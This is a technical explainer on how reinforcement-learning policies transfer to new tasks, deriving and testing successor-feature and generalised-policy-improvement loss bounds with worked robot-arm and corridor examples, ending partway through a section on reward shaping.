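# How well a trained policy performs on tasks outside its training family, and how distance to the training tasks bounds the loss

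## Tasks, policies and what counts as outside the training family

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation, and this policy is suited to the rewards used in training. Suppose a robot arm has learned to reach four targets and must now reach a fifth. It may do nearly as well as if it had practised on the fifth target from the start, or it may do badly. One body of theory places the old and new tasks in a common space and uses the distance between them to calculate the most reward the arm can lose.

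Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, set up this case in a physics simulator with a two-jointed arm. At each time step, a motor turns each joint one way, the other way or not at all, which makes nine possible actions. The researchers defined twelve targets, trained on four and held out the other eight. The reward at each step is higher the closer the tip of the arm is to the current target.

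### Decision processes, values and loss

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which has five parts:

$$M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \gamma).$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states. For the arm, a state is four numbers: the angle and angular velocity of each joint. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The dynamics $p(s'|s,a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and "Markov" means that this probability depends on nothing earlier than $s$ and $a$. The reward function $r(s,a,s')$ gives the reward for the step. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of future rewards, so a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With the arm's $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its original value. From here on, a task is one such process with all five parts specified.

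A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state. Its value function is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward of step $t$. This is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ ever after. An optimal policy $\pi^*$ has a value at least as high as every other policy's, in every state and for every action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for the arm. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ turns up again and again in the guarantees, because a small fault that recurs at every step adds up in the same way.

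Two tasks give one policy two different values, so the notation needs a subscript for the task: $Q_i^{\pi}$ is the value of $\pi$ on task $i$. The loss of $\pi$ on task $i$ is then

$$Q_i^{\pi_i^*}(s,a) - Q_i^{\pi}(s,a),$$

the value of the best policy for that task minus the value of the policy actually in use. It is never negative. It is zero when the policy does as well as any policy could.

Much of the experimental literature reports the generalisation gap instead of the loss. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define this gap as the average return on the training tasks minus the average return on the test tasks. ("Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no practice on the new task.) They point out that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, since it is equally bad everywhere. A policy can also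 have a gap when its loss is zero. If the fifth target lies just beyond the arm's reach, for example, even a perfect policy will earn less there than on the other four.

### Rewards as features times weights

To speak of a distance between tasks, one needs coordinates for them. Barreto and colleagues get theirs by writing the reward as an inner product,

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^{\top} w,$$

where $\phi$ is a list of $d$ features of the step and $w$ is a list of $d$ weights. The features record what happened, and the weights set what each happening is worth. In a follow-up, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, suggest thinking of features as salient events that the agent may want or want to avoid.

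The arm has twelve features, one for each target, and each equals 1 minus the distance from the tip to that target (the distances in this simulator stay below 1). The task of reaching the fifth target is defined by a weight vector with a 1 in fifth place and zeros elsewhere. Equal weights on two targets reward the arm for staying close to both, and a negative weight rewards it for keeping away from a target. Barreto and colleagues also give the example of a firm whose production line is stable while the prices of its goods change. The goods are the features, the prices are the weights, and each new price list is a new task.

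Once the features are fixed, each task's reward is a weighted sum of them, so a task is specified by its weight vector $w$ in $d$-dimensional space. The task family $\mathcal{M}^{\phi}$ contains the tasks for every $w$, all with the same states, actions, dynamics and discount. The training set contains a few of these tasks, and the weight distance between two tasks is $\|w-w'\|$.

Writing the reward as an inner product of features and weights is restrictive only when one list of features has to serve many tasks. For a single task, the reward itself can be the only feature, with weight 1.

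### Successor features

The arm has a stored policy for target 1, and somebody wants to know its value on target 5. The direct way is to run the policy for a long time and add up the new reward. Features make that unnecessary. Putting the inner product into the definition of the value function gives

$$Q_w^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi_t^{\top} w\right] = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi_t\right]^{\top} w = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w,$$

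where $\phi_t$ stands for the features of step $t$, and every expectation starts from state $s$ and action $a$. The middle step is legitimate because $w$ is the same at every time step and in every possible future, so it comes out of both the sum and the expectation. What remains inside, $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the vector of successor features: for each feature, the discounted total of it that the policy will meet.

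Suppose the policy for target 1 has brought the tip to rest on target 1, and target 5 is 0.3 away. Each further step yields 1 unit of feature 1 and 0.7 units of feature 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the infinite sums are 10 and 7, so the policy is worth 10 on the task of reaching target 1 and 7 on the task of reaching target 5. Calculating the second value requires only one multiplication by a new $w$, with no movement or learning. Since no policy can collect more than 10, staying at target 1 when the task is to reach target 5 loses at most 3.

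Successor features descend from Peter Dayan's successor representation of 1993, in which the features are simply the states. There $\psi$ counts the policy's discounted visits to each state; the same count over states and actions is the policy's occupancy. Learning $\psi$ takes no new machinery, because it obeys the same kind of recursion as an ordinary value function, with features in the place of rewards:

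$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \psi^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))\right].$$

Any method that learns values can therefore learn successor features, though it needs $d$ outputs instead of one. Whoever sets a new task may supply its weights, as they do for the arm. Otherwise, the agent can estimate the weights by regression from rewards it has observed.

$\psi$ depends on the policy and the dynamics but not on $w$, so a stored $\psi$ remains valid when the reward changes but not when the dynamics change.

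### Generalised policy improvement

A policy library with $n$ policies now yields $n$ value functions for the new task, almost for free. One could pick the policy with the highest value at the start and stick with it. Generalised policy improvement (GPI) is more flexible, because it chooses afresh in every state:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_{a}\, \max_{i}\, \tilde{Q}^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

The agent looks up the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. The tilde marks an estimate. The arm might start its swing with an action from the policy for target 2 and finish with one from the policy for target 4, so the combined behaviour need not match any policy in the library.

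Barreto and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true value, for all states, actions and stored policies, then

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\geq\; \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With exact values, GPI does at least as well as any stored policy, from any state. Let $Q_{\max}$ be the highest true value that any stored policy gives to an action in a state. Suppose an agent takes some action, chooses by GPI in the next state, and then receives a return equal to the $Q_{\max}$ of that choice. GPI picks the action with the highest $Q_{\max}$, which is at least as good as the action any stored policy would have picked. The agent's total return is therefore at least the $Q_{\max}$ of its first action. Letting GPI choose in each later state as well, one state at a time, never lowers this total, and in the limit GPI makes every choice after the first.

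Errors in the estimates weaken each of these steps slightly. Each round can lose up to $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$, and the discounted sum of those losses is $\epsilon(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. Passing from the estimated maximum back to the true one adds another $\epsilon$, for a total of $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For the arm, that is $20\epsilon$. Values there run from 0 to 10, so an error of 0.1 allows a shortfall of 2, and an error of 0.5 allows a shortfall of 10, which is the full range and makes the bound uninformative. The bound also requires $\epsilon$ to be the worst error anywhere, which is hard to establish for a neural network.

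*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) restates the guarantee for exact values with a strict "greater than". The strict inequality cannot hold in general, because the library may already contain an optimal policy for the new task, which GPI cannot beat. GPI does improve on every stored policy, at least in some states, when different policies are best in different states.

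The theorem compares GPI with the stored policies, not with the optimal policy, so if all four stored policies perform very poorly on the fifth target, GPI may too. Bounding the loss also requires the weight distance from the new task to the nearest training task, which Barreto and colleagues introduce in a second theorem.

### Four ways to be outside

Researchers often call a test "out of distribution" when it differs from training, but the label doesn't specify what differs. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) list five things that can change: where the agent starts, what it observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, the dynamics, and the reward. They looked at published benchmarks and ran small grid-world experiments with three standard learning algorithms. The ranking of methods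 depended on what had changed, and no method was best under every change. They conclude that robustness to one kind of change does not establish robustness to another.

For somebody with a policy library and a weight vector, four cases need separating. (A new starting position is not among them. The inequalities above hold from every state, so it costs nothing extra, provided that $\epsilon$ really does cover every state.)

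**A new task within the span of the features.** The fifth target is one of the eight that Barreto and colleagues held out. A feature for it exists, its weight vector is known, and the stored successor features give the correct value of every policy in the library. Only a policy trained for this task is missing. The guarantee has to bound how much that policy could have added, and weight distance is enough to do this.

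**A reward outside the span.** Suppose a thirteenth target is added to the table without a feature of its own. As a function of the tip's position, the distance to a point has a sharp kink at that point. The twelve existing features have their kinks at the twelve old targets, so no weighting of them reproduces the new reward. The residual is the difference between the new reward and the best-fitting weighted sum of the features. The arm can still use the best-fitting weights, but the values it computes are then for a neighbouring task. In 2018, Barreto and colleagues widened the family from $\mathcal{M}^{\phi}$ to all tasks with the same dynamics, whatever their reward. Their guarantee for the wider family has an additional term for the mismatch in reward.

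A task can fall outside the training family because its dynamics have changed, as when someone bolts a weight to the robot's forearm. The loss can then be large even if the target is one of the original four and the weight distance is therefore exactly zero. The stored successor features describe how the arm moved before the change, so even re-evaluating the old policies gives wrong values. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) note that earlier successor-feature frameworks all assume shared transition probabilities. They derive a guarantee with a separate term for the difference between old and new dynamics, assuming that the dynamics are also weighted sums of known features.

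An agent can fail on a task well inside the training family if it is not told that the task has changed. For example, if the operator moves the goal from target 1 to target 5 but the weight vector $w$ still has its 1 in first position, the arm keeps reaching for target 1. This happens even if the library contains the optimal policy for target 5, because re-evaluation and GPI both need the new $w$.

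This last case fits what Kirk and colleagues call a contextual Markov decision process, a collection of tasks in which a parameter, the context, determines the reward, the dynamics and the rest. Their definition leaves open whether the agent observes the context, and in practice it often observes only part of it. A self-driving car, for example, knows its destination but has to infer some of the other conditions of the drive. In the 2016 experiments, the agents always knew the context. The arm received its weight vector from the environment, and in a companion navigation experiment a signal announced each new task. Barreto and colleagues remark that an agent could detect a change itself by watching for errors in its reward predictions, though that works only while it still receives rewards. An outsider who knows that the arm is running the optimal policy for target 1 can still bound its loss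 on target 5 using the distance between those two tasks, even if a third training task lies nearer. If nobody has shown that a trained network is near-optimal for any particular task, there is no task from which to measure that distance.

No single formula covers all four cases. Kirk and colleagues think it almost certainly impossible to prove a performance guarantee from the contextual model alone, since one can build collections of tasks in which the training contexts reveal nothing about the new ones. Any guarantee must therefore assume some further structure, and each case allows a different assumption. Di Ventura and colleagues combine several bounds in one scheme with three sources of error: a policy search that misses the best policy, a reward that the representation does not capture, and imperfect learning. The scheme covers the in-span and out-of-span cases and the $\epsilon$ of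 GPI. It has no term for altered dynamics or for an uninformed agent, because it holds the dynamics fixed and gives the agent the reward.

### A bound is not a forecast

If its premises hold, each of these guarantees gives an upper bound on the loss, but the actual loss may be lower. A task with a higher bound can therefore have a lower loss. For example, if the arm's bound is 4 for one new target and 6 for another, the loss could be 3 on the first and zero on the second. The arm's values run from 0 to 10, so a bound of 10 or more is vacuous, since it would hold for any policy, including a random one.

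A prediction is an estimate based on measurements, made for example by running the arm on a dozen targets, plotting loss against distance and reading off a value for the next target. It will usually be closer to the true loss than the bound is, but it can be too high or too low, especially when the new task is unlike those in the plot. If the loss turns out to be 5, a prediction of 4 was merely inaccurate, whereas a bound of 4 must have rested on a false premise.

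## Computing a loss guarantee from the nearest training task

The second theorem of Barreto and colleagues uses the weight distance to limit the loss of GPI. Let $w_i$ be the weights of the new task, and let the library hold an optimal policy for each training task $j$, with weights $w_j$. If every value estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the GPI policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$Q_i^{\pi_i^*}(s,a) - Q_i^{\pi}(s,a) \;\leq\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \|w_i - w_j\| + \epsilon\right)$$

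in every state and for every action. Here $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector that any state and action can produce, and the minimum picks out the nearest training task.

The factor $2/(1-\gamma)$ in the bound is large. In the navigation experiment by Barreto and colleagues, an agent crosses four rooms, picks up objects of three classes and earns a reward of 1 at the goal. The discount factor is 0.95, so $2/(1-\gamma)$ is 40. The features record which class of object the agent is touching and whether it is at the goal, and if no two of these overlap, $\phi_{\max}$ is 1. Even with perfect value estimates, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 1, the reward for reaching the goal once, only if a training task lies within 0.025 of the new one. That distance is small, since the weight of each object class ranges from −1 to 1.

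The theorem's guarantee is the same if the agent gets the values that GPI needs by some method other than successor features. Nikulski and colleagues derived a bound for changing dynamics in which weight distance and estimation error remain as two of the four terms.

### Where the factor 2 comes from

The proof uses two lemmas about how values change when only the reward changes. Let $\delta$ be the reward distance between tasks $i$ and $j$, the largest difference between their rewards over all states and actions.

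Run one fixed policy on both tasks. The dynamics are the same, so the policy visits the same states with the same probabilities, and only the payments differ. At step $t$ they differ by at most $\delta$, which discounting reduces to $\gamma^t\delta$. Hence

$$|Q_i^{\pi}(s,a) - Q_j^{\pi}(s,a)| \;\leq\; \delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The second lemma gives the same limit for the optimal values, even though the two tasks may have different optimal policies. Take the policy that is optimal for task $i$ and run it on task $j$. By the first lemma its value falls by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, and the optimal policy for task $j$ does at least as well there. So the optimal value of task $j$ is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ below that of task $i$. Exchanging the tasks gives the other direction:

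$$|Q_i^{\pi_i^*}(s,a) - Q_j^{\pi_j^*}(s,a)| \;\leq\; \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

(Barreto and colleagues prove both lemmas by recursion. If $\Delta$ is the largest difference in value anywhere, it consists of at most $\delta$ now and $\gamma\Delta$ later, so $\Delta \leq \delta + \gamma\Delta$, which rearranges to the same result.)

Now suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\delta$ is 0.1 and the optimal policy for the old task is worth 8 on that task. On the new task the best achievable value may be as high as 9, and the old policy may be worth as little as 7. The gap is then 2. In symbols,

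$$Q_i^{\pi_i^*} - Q_i^{\pi_j^*} = \left(Q_i^{\pi_i^*} - Q_j^{\pi_j^*}\right) + \left(Q_j^{\pi_j^*} - Q_i^{\pi_j^*}\right) \;\leq\; \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first bracket is the change in the optimal value, and the second is the change in the old policy's value. Each can contribute $\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

The rewards of the two tasks differ by $\phi^{\top}(w_i - w_j)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so $\delta \leq \phi_{\max}\|w_i - w_j\|$. GPI is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ worse than stored policy $j$. These results hold for every $j$, so we can use the $j$ that gives the smallest bound. The agent does not need to identify the nearest training task.

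In *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games*, Amatya, Ren and colleagues (2025) extend the first lemma to games in which two opponents take turns. The extended lemma compares one pair of strategies across two games. They describe it as a bound on the gap between the transferred policy and the optimal policy of the target game, but bounding that gap also requires a bound on how much the optimal value changes between the games.

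Learned policies are seldom exactly optimal, even on their own training tasks. If stored policy $j$ loses up to $\eta_j$ on task $j$, then by the same argument the bound increases by $\eta_j$, without the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$. The nearest training task may then no longer give the best guarantee, because a better-trained policy from a slightly more distant task can have a smaller total bound.

Errors in the weights can increase the bound more. Barreto and colleagues include them in $\epsilon$. A vector of successor features can be as long as $\phi_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\phi_{\max} = 1$, an error of 0.01 in the weights can change a value by 0.1. The bound multiplies this by 20, which adds 2. Treating the estimated weights as a separate task, measuring the distance from that task, and counting the error as a small mismatch in reward gives a tighter bound, because the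 error then adds only $20 \times 0.01 = 0.2$. The guarantee that Barreto and colleagues published in 2018 for rewards outside the span allows this.

### The corridor example

We can compare the bound with the exact loss in a small environment that has a start state, a corridor and three loops. The agent cannot leave a loop after entering it. Transitions are deterministic, there are two features, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

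From the start, "left" enters a loop that gives features (1, 0) at every step, including the first, and "right" enters one that gives (0, 1) in the same way. "Up" gives (0, 0) and leads to the corridor. There, "forward" enters a loop that gives (0.7, 0.7) at every step, while "back" gives (0, 0) and returns the agent to the start. The longest feature vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have length 1, while (0.7, 0.7) has length 0.99.

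A reward of 1 per step is again worth 10, so the successor features are (10, 0) for going left, (0, 10) for going right and (7, 7) for going forward from the corridor. Going up and then forward gives 0.9 × (7, 7) = (6.3, 6.3), because the rewards start one step later.

The training tasks have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). On the first, going left is worth 10 and going up and then forward is worth 6.3, so the optimal policy goes left. If the agent is in the corridor, going forward is worth 7, but returning to the start and then going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it goes back. The policy for (0, 1) is the same with "right" in place of "left", so neither stored policy ever chooses "forward".

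Suppose a new task has $w = (1, 0.1)$. The nearest training task is (1, 0), at a distance of 0.1, so the bound on the loss is $20 \times 0.1 = 2$. Going left is worth 10, going right is worth 1, and going up and forward is worth 6.93. GPI goes left, which is optimal, so the loss is 0.

With $w = (1, 1)$, both training tasks are at a distance of 1 and the bound is 20. The best plan from the start is now up and forward, worth 12.6. GPI doesn't find it. It values "up" by what the stored policies would do next, and both of them would turn round in the corridor and reach their own loop two steps late, for a value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. "Left" and "right" are each worth 10, so GPI takes one of those and loses 2.6. (The loss here compares the two policies with each making its own first move. The theorem above has them share a first action, but its proof works for either comparison.)

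If the same agent begins in the corridor, its loss is zero. "Forward" has a value of 14 under either stored policy, because the loop leaves no further choices, and "back" has a value of 9. GPI can find a good plan that needs one action the stored policies don't take, but from the start the good plan needs two.

No policy can lose more than 14 on this task. A policy that moves back and forth between the start and the corridor forever loses that much, because it earns nothing when it could earn 14 from the corridor. A bound of 20 is therefore vacuous.

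### Where the loss begins

Between these two tasks lie all those with $w = (1, y)$, for $y$ from 0.1 to 1. The nearest training task is (1, 0) throughout (at $y = 1$ the other one is equally near), so the bound is $20y$. Going left is worth 10 whatever $y$ is, and going up and forward is worth $6.3(1+y)$. The second overtakes the first when

$$y = \frac{10}{6.3} - 1 \approx 0.59.$$

Up to that point GPI loses nothing. Beyond it, the loss at the start is $6.3y - 3.7$.

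| $y$ | Bound | Loss at the start | Greatest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 1.03 | 12.25 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.6 | 14 |

The value of a fixed policy is an inner product with $w$, so each policy's value changes linearly as $y$ grows. The optimal value at any $y$ is given by the highest line. The line for going left is flat at 10, and the line for going up and forward climbs at a rate of 6.3. As long as the flat line is highest, the stored policy is still optimal and the loss is exactly zero, however far $w$ has moved. Loss can appear only when the best policy changes, and the weight distance does not determine when that happens, so the bound has to start rising as soon as $w$ moves.

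The best policy can change without causing any loss, though. In the corridor, the best action switches from "back" to "forward" at $y = 2/7$ (about 0.29), and GPI switches at the same point.

On this line of tasks, the bound reaches the greatest possible loss at $y = 7/13$, about 0.54, where the agent's loss is still zero. So the bound is vacuous for every task on which the agent has a loss. It is more informative in other environments.

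### A test for vacuity

One can check for a vacuous bound without solving the new task. Every reward on task $i$ lies between $-\phi_{\max}\|w_i\|$ and $+\phi_{\max}\|w_i\|$, so every value lies between those limits divided by $1-\gamma$. No policy, however bad, can lose more than the width of that range:

$$\frac{2\,\phi_{\max}\,\|w_i\|}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is the theorem's distance term with $\|w_i\|$ in place of the distance to the nearest training task. The weight bound is therefore vacuous once that distance is at least $\|w_i\|$.

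A task whose weights are all zero always gives zero reward, so every policy is optimal for it, including a random one. This task can be added to the training set without any training, and its distance from the new task is $\|w_i\|$. Training therefore improves the guarantee only if it produces a policy for a task closer to the new one than $\|w_i\|$.

The discount factor cancels out of the comparison because it inflates the bound and the greatest possible loss equally, so a long horizon does not by itself make the distance term vacuous. It does require value estimates with a smaller error relative to the largest value. The $\epsilon$ term alone makes the bound vacuous once $\epsilon$ reaches $\phi_{\max}\|w_i\|$, the largest possible reward in a single step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, values can be a hundred times that large, so in every state the estimates have to be accurate to better than 1%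 of the largest value.

A bound can pass this test and still be vacuous. For $w = (1, 1)$ in the corridor example, the nearest training task is at a distance of 1 and the weight vector has length 1.41, yet 20 is more than the greatest possible loss. The test allows for rewards of either sign, and in the corridor they are never negative. If the highest and lowest rewards on the new task are available, a sharper check is to compare the bound with

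$$\frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 14 here.

The robot arm from the original experiments fails even the lenient version. Each of its tasks has one weight of 1 and eleven zeros, so any two tasks are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart, and each is at distance 1 from the zero task. Each of the eight held-out targets is therefore farther from the nearest training task than from the zero task. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weight bound is at least 28, although no value exceeds 10. Barreto and colleagues nevertheless report that as the arm trained on its four targets, its performance on the held-out ones also improved, which the theorem does not explain.

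Much of the bound's looseness comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step, and we can avoid it by stopping the proof just before that step. Suppose, as before, that target 5 is 0.3 away from target 1. By the triangle inequality, the tip's distances to the two targets never differ by more than 0.3. The reward distance is therefore at most 0.3, and the bound becomes $20 \times 0.3 = 6$, which is loose but still informative. The length of $w_i - w_j$ is a crude measure of how different two tasks are, and rescaling the weights changes it without changing any optimal policy.

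### Can the constant be improved?

The fixed-policy lemma behind the constant $2/(1-\gamma)$ is already exact. A single state that loops back to itself, with reward 1 in one task and $1-\delta$ in the other, attains its bound of $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the exact worst-case error in a policy's value when the agent computes it from a model with errors in both reward and dynamics. This error is often much smaller than the traditional bound, but when the dynamics are correct, the formula reduces to the same $\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

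That leaves the doubling. Lobel and Parr get it by a slightly different route, which shows what a worst case has to look like. Write $V^{\pi}(s)$ for the value of following $\pi$ from state $s$, first action included. Then

$$V_i^{\pi_i^*} - V_i^{\pi_j^*} = \left(V_i^{\pi_i^*} - V_j^{\pi_i^*}\right) + \left(V_j^{\pi_i^*} - V_j^{\pi_j^*}\right) + \left(V_j^{\pi_j^*} - V_i^{\pi_j^*}\right).$$

The middle bracket compares two policies on the old task, where $\pi_j^*$ is optimal, so it cannot be positive. The loss reaches its limit only if the two policies perform equally well on the old task and the change of task raises one policy's reward by $\delta$ and lowers the other's by $\delta$ at every step.

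An agent that simply runs its stored policy can lose as much as the bound allows. Suppose the start state leads to two loops, one giving −1 of a feature at each step and the other +1, and the feature has zero weight in training. The stored policy happens to take the first loop. If the feature then gets a positive weight $y$, the agent collects $-y$ per step instead of $+y$ and loses $2y/(1-\gamma)$, which equals the bound.

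GPI would escape this trap, because the good loop is one action away. In fact GPI with exact values always does a little better than the theorem promises. Let $a^*$ be the first action of the new task's optimal policy. GPI does at least as well as taking $a^*$ and then following stored policy $j$. That plan and the optimal policy earn the same reward on the first step, so they can differ only from the second step onwards, where discounting has already taken effect. The loss is therefore at most

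$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\phi_{\max}\,\min_j\|w_i - w_j\|.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor is 18 instead of 20.

A modified corridor proves that no further reduction is possible in general. From the start, "left" enters a loop that yields (0.01, −1) at every step, while "up" yields (0, −1) once and leads to the corridor. There, "aside" enters the same loop, and "forward" enters one that yields (0, 1) at every step. The only training task has weights (1, 0), so its reward is 0.01 per step in the first loop and zero everywhere else. The stored policy therefore takes "left" at the start and "aside" in the corridor.

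With new weights of (1, 0.5) and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first loop now gives a reward of −0.49 per step, for a value of −49. The stored policy would turn aside after "up", so GPI evaluates "up" at −0.5 + 0.99 × (−49) = −49.01. This is slightly lower than −49, so GPI goes left and gets −49. Going up and then forward would have been worth −0.5 + 0.99 × 50 = 49. The loss is therefore 98, and the theorem's bound, at a distance of 0.5, is 100. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is 8.9 and the bound is 10. As $\gamma$ approaches 1 and the 0.01 shrinks towards zero, the ratio of loss to bound approaches 1.

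The bound is vacuous in this environment, even though it is nearly attained, because the greatest possible loss is 99. Suppose we add a second room, which the agent cannot reach from this start, with a choice between loops that give (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The greatest possible loss on the new task rises to 200, while the bound and the loss from the original start do not change. So the constant is needed even where the bound is informative.

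A smaller guarantee therefore has to use information besides the distance. One candidate is the values of the stored policies on the new task, which replace half of the proof's worst case with a computed number. Another is a model of the environment. In *Multi-Step Generalized Policy Improvement by Leveraging Approximate Models*, Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues let the agent use such a model to plan $h$ steps ahead before it relies on the stored values. In their version of the theorem, planning multiplies the $\epsilon$ term by $\gamma^h$ but does not change the distance term for any $h$.

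That is more cautious than necessary. Another theorem in the same paper shows that, with an exact model and exact values, the agent does at least as well as $h$ steps of perfect planning applied to the stored values. Each step multiplies the remaining gap to the optimum by $\gamma$, so $h$ steps multiply the distance term by $\gamma^h$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, seven steps more than halve it. In the original corridor, one step removes the loss on $w = (1,1)$. Planning one step ahead from the start shows that a return of 14 is available in the corridor, so the agent values "up" at 12.6 and takes it.

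Errors in the model loosen the bound. If the model's dynamics are correct but its rewards are off by up to 0.05, the bound of Alegre and colleagues grows by 1 for one step of planning and by about 5.2 for seven. At a weight distance of 0.1, where the bound without planning is 2, planning seven steps with such a model would give the agent a worse guarantee than not planning.

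## Choosing a distance that ignores differences that do not matter

If every reward in a task becomes ten times as large, every policy's value also grows tenfold, so the best policy stays the best. In the corridor example, this changes the training task's weights from (1, 0) to (10, 0). The stored policy still goes left, which is optimal, so its loss is zero. But the two tasks are 9 apart, so the bound on the loss is 20 × 9 = 180, even though no value in the new task exceeds 100.

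The distance between weights here includes a difference that does not affect which policy is best. Removing such differences before measuring the distance gives a smaller bound on the loss and requires no change to the agent or its library.

### Distance to a ray

A policy that is optimal for weights $w_j$ is also optimal for $c\,w_j$, for any positive $c$. It is optimal for $c = 0$ too, as every policy is. These weight vectors form a ray that starts at the origin and passes through $w_j$. Training on one task therefore solves every task on its ray, and the proof of the bound works from any of them. The best choice is the point of the ray nearest to the new weights $w_i$:

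$$\min_{c \geq 0}\|w_i - c\,w_j\| = \begin{cases}\|w_i\|\sin\theta & \text{if } \theta < 90^\circ\\ \|w_i\| & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w_i$ and $w_j$. When the angle is below 90 degrees, the origin, $w_i$ and the nearest point form a right triangle with $w_i$ as its longest side, and $c$ is $w_i^{\top}w_j/\|w_j\|^2$. Beyond 90 degrees this $c$ would be negative. A negative multiplier turns the best policy into the worst, so the nearest permitted point is the origin.

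In the corridor example, $w = (3, 0.3)$ is 2.02 from (1, 0), which gives a bound of about 40, although no policy can lose more than 30. The nearest point on the ray is (3, 0), at a distance of 0.3, which lowers the bound to 6.

The corrected distance term is $\sin\theta$ times the lenient limit on any policy's loss, $2\phi_{\max}\|w_i\|/(1-\gamma)$, so at 30 degrees it is half that limit. At 90 degrees or more, the training task gives no better guarantee than the task whose weights are all zero. This applies to the robot arm, whose targets have weight vectors at right angles to one another. The correction lowers its bound from at least 28 to at least 20, which is still vacuous.

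The errors scale as well. A stored policy that loses up to $\eta_j$ on its own task can lose up to $c\,\eta_j$ on the scaled one. $\epsilon$ has to bound the error in the values on the new task, so the same error in the successor features adds ten times as much to $\epsilon$ for (10, 0) as for (1, 0).

### Constant offsets

Adding a constant $b$ to every reward raises every policy's value by $b/(1-\gamma)$, so again the best policy stays the same. (The constant has to apply forever. If payments stop once the agent reaches a goal, a bonus for each step can make it worthwhile to stay away from the goal.)

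One may therefore choose the offset that brings the two rewards closest together. Suppose the difference $r_i - c\,r_j$ is never below $m$ and never above $M$. Subtracting the midpoint leaves a reward distance of $(M-m)/2$, and the bound on the loss with exact values becomes

$$\frac{M-m}{1-\gamma}.$$

The corrected bound uses the range of the reward difference instead of twice its largest absolute value. In the corridor example, the rewards for (1, $y$) and (1, 0) differ by $y$ times the second feature, which lies between 0 and 1. The range is therefore $y$, and the bound is $10y$ instead of $20y$. At $y = 1$ the bound is 10, while the actual loss is 2.6 and the greatest possible loss is 14. The corrected bound is informative all along this line of tasks, even where the weight bound was vacuous.

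For the arm, an offset does not lower the bound, which stays at 6. If target 5 is 0.3 from target 1, the difference between the two rewards is −0.3 when the tip is at target 1 and +0.3 when it is at target 5, a range of 0.6.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add small rewards for progress, so that an agent doesn't have to stumble on the goal by chance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are harmless. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the reward to

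$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a long run, the additions cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The step into a state adds $\gamma\Phi$ of that state, and the next step subtracts the same state's $\Phi$, discounted by one more factor of $\gamma$. Since the policy doesn't affect $\Phi(s_0)$, the ranking of policies from any start is unchanged. A constant offset $b$ is the special case in which every state has the potential $b/(\gamma - 1)$.

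Suppose a robot is either in the yard or at its dock, and can stay or move at each step. It earns 1 for each step that begins and ends at the dock. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going to the dock and staying there has value 9 from the yard and 10 from the dock. The yard has potential 0 and the dock has potential 20. The last column below shows a cruder change, which adds a bonus of 18 for arriving at the dock but no penalty for leaving it.

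| Step | Original reward | With shaping | With bonus only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard to yard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yard to dock | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Dock to yard | 0 | −20 | 0 |
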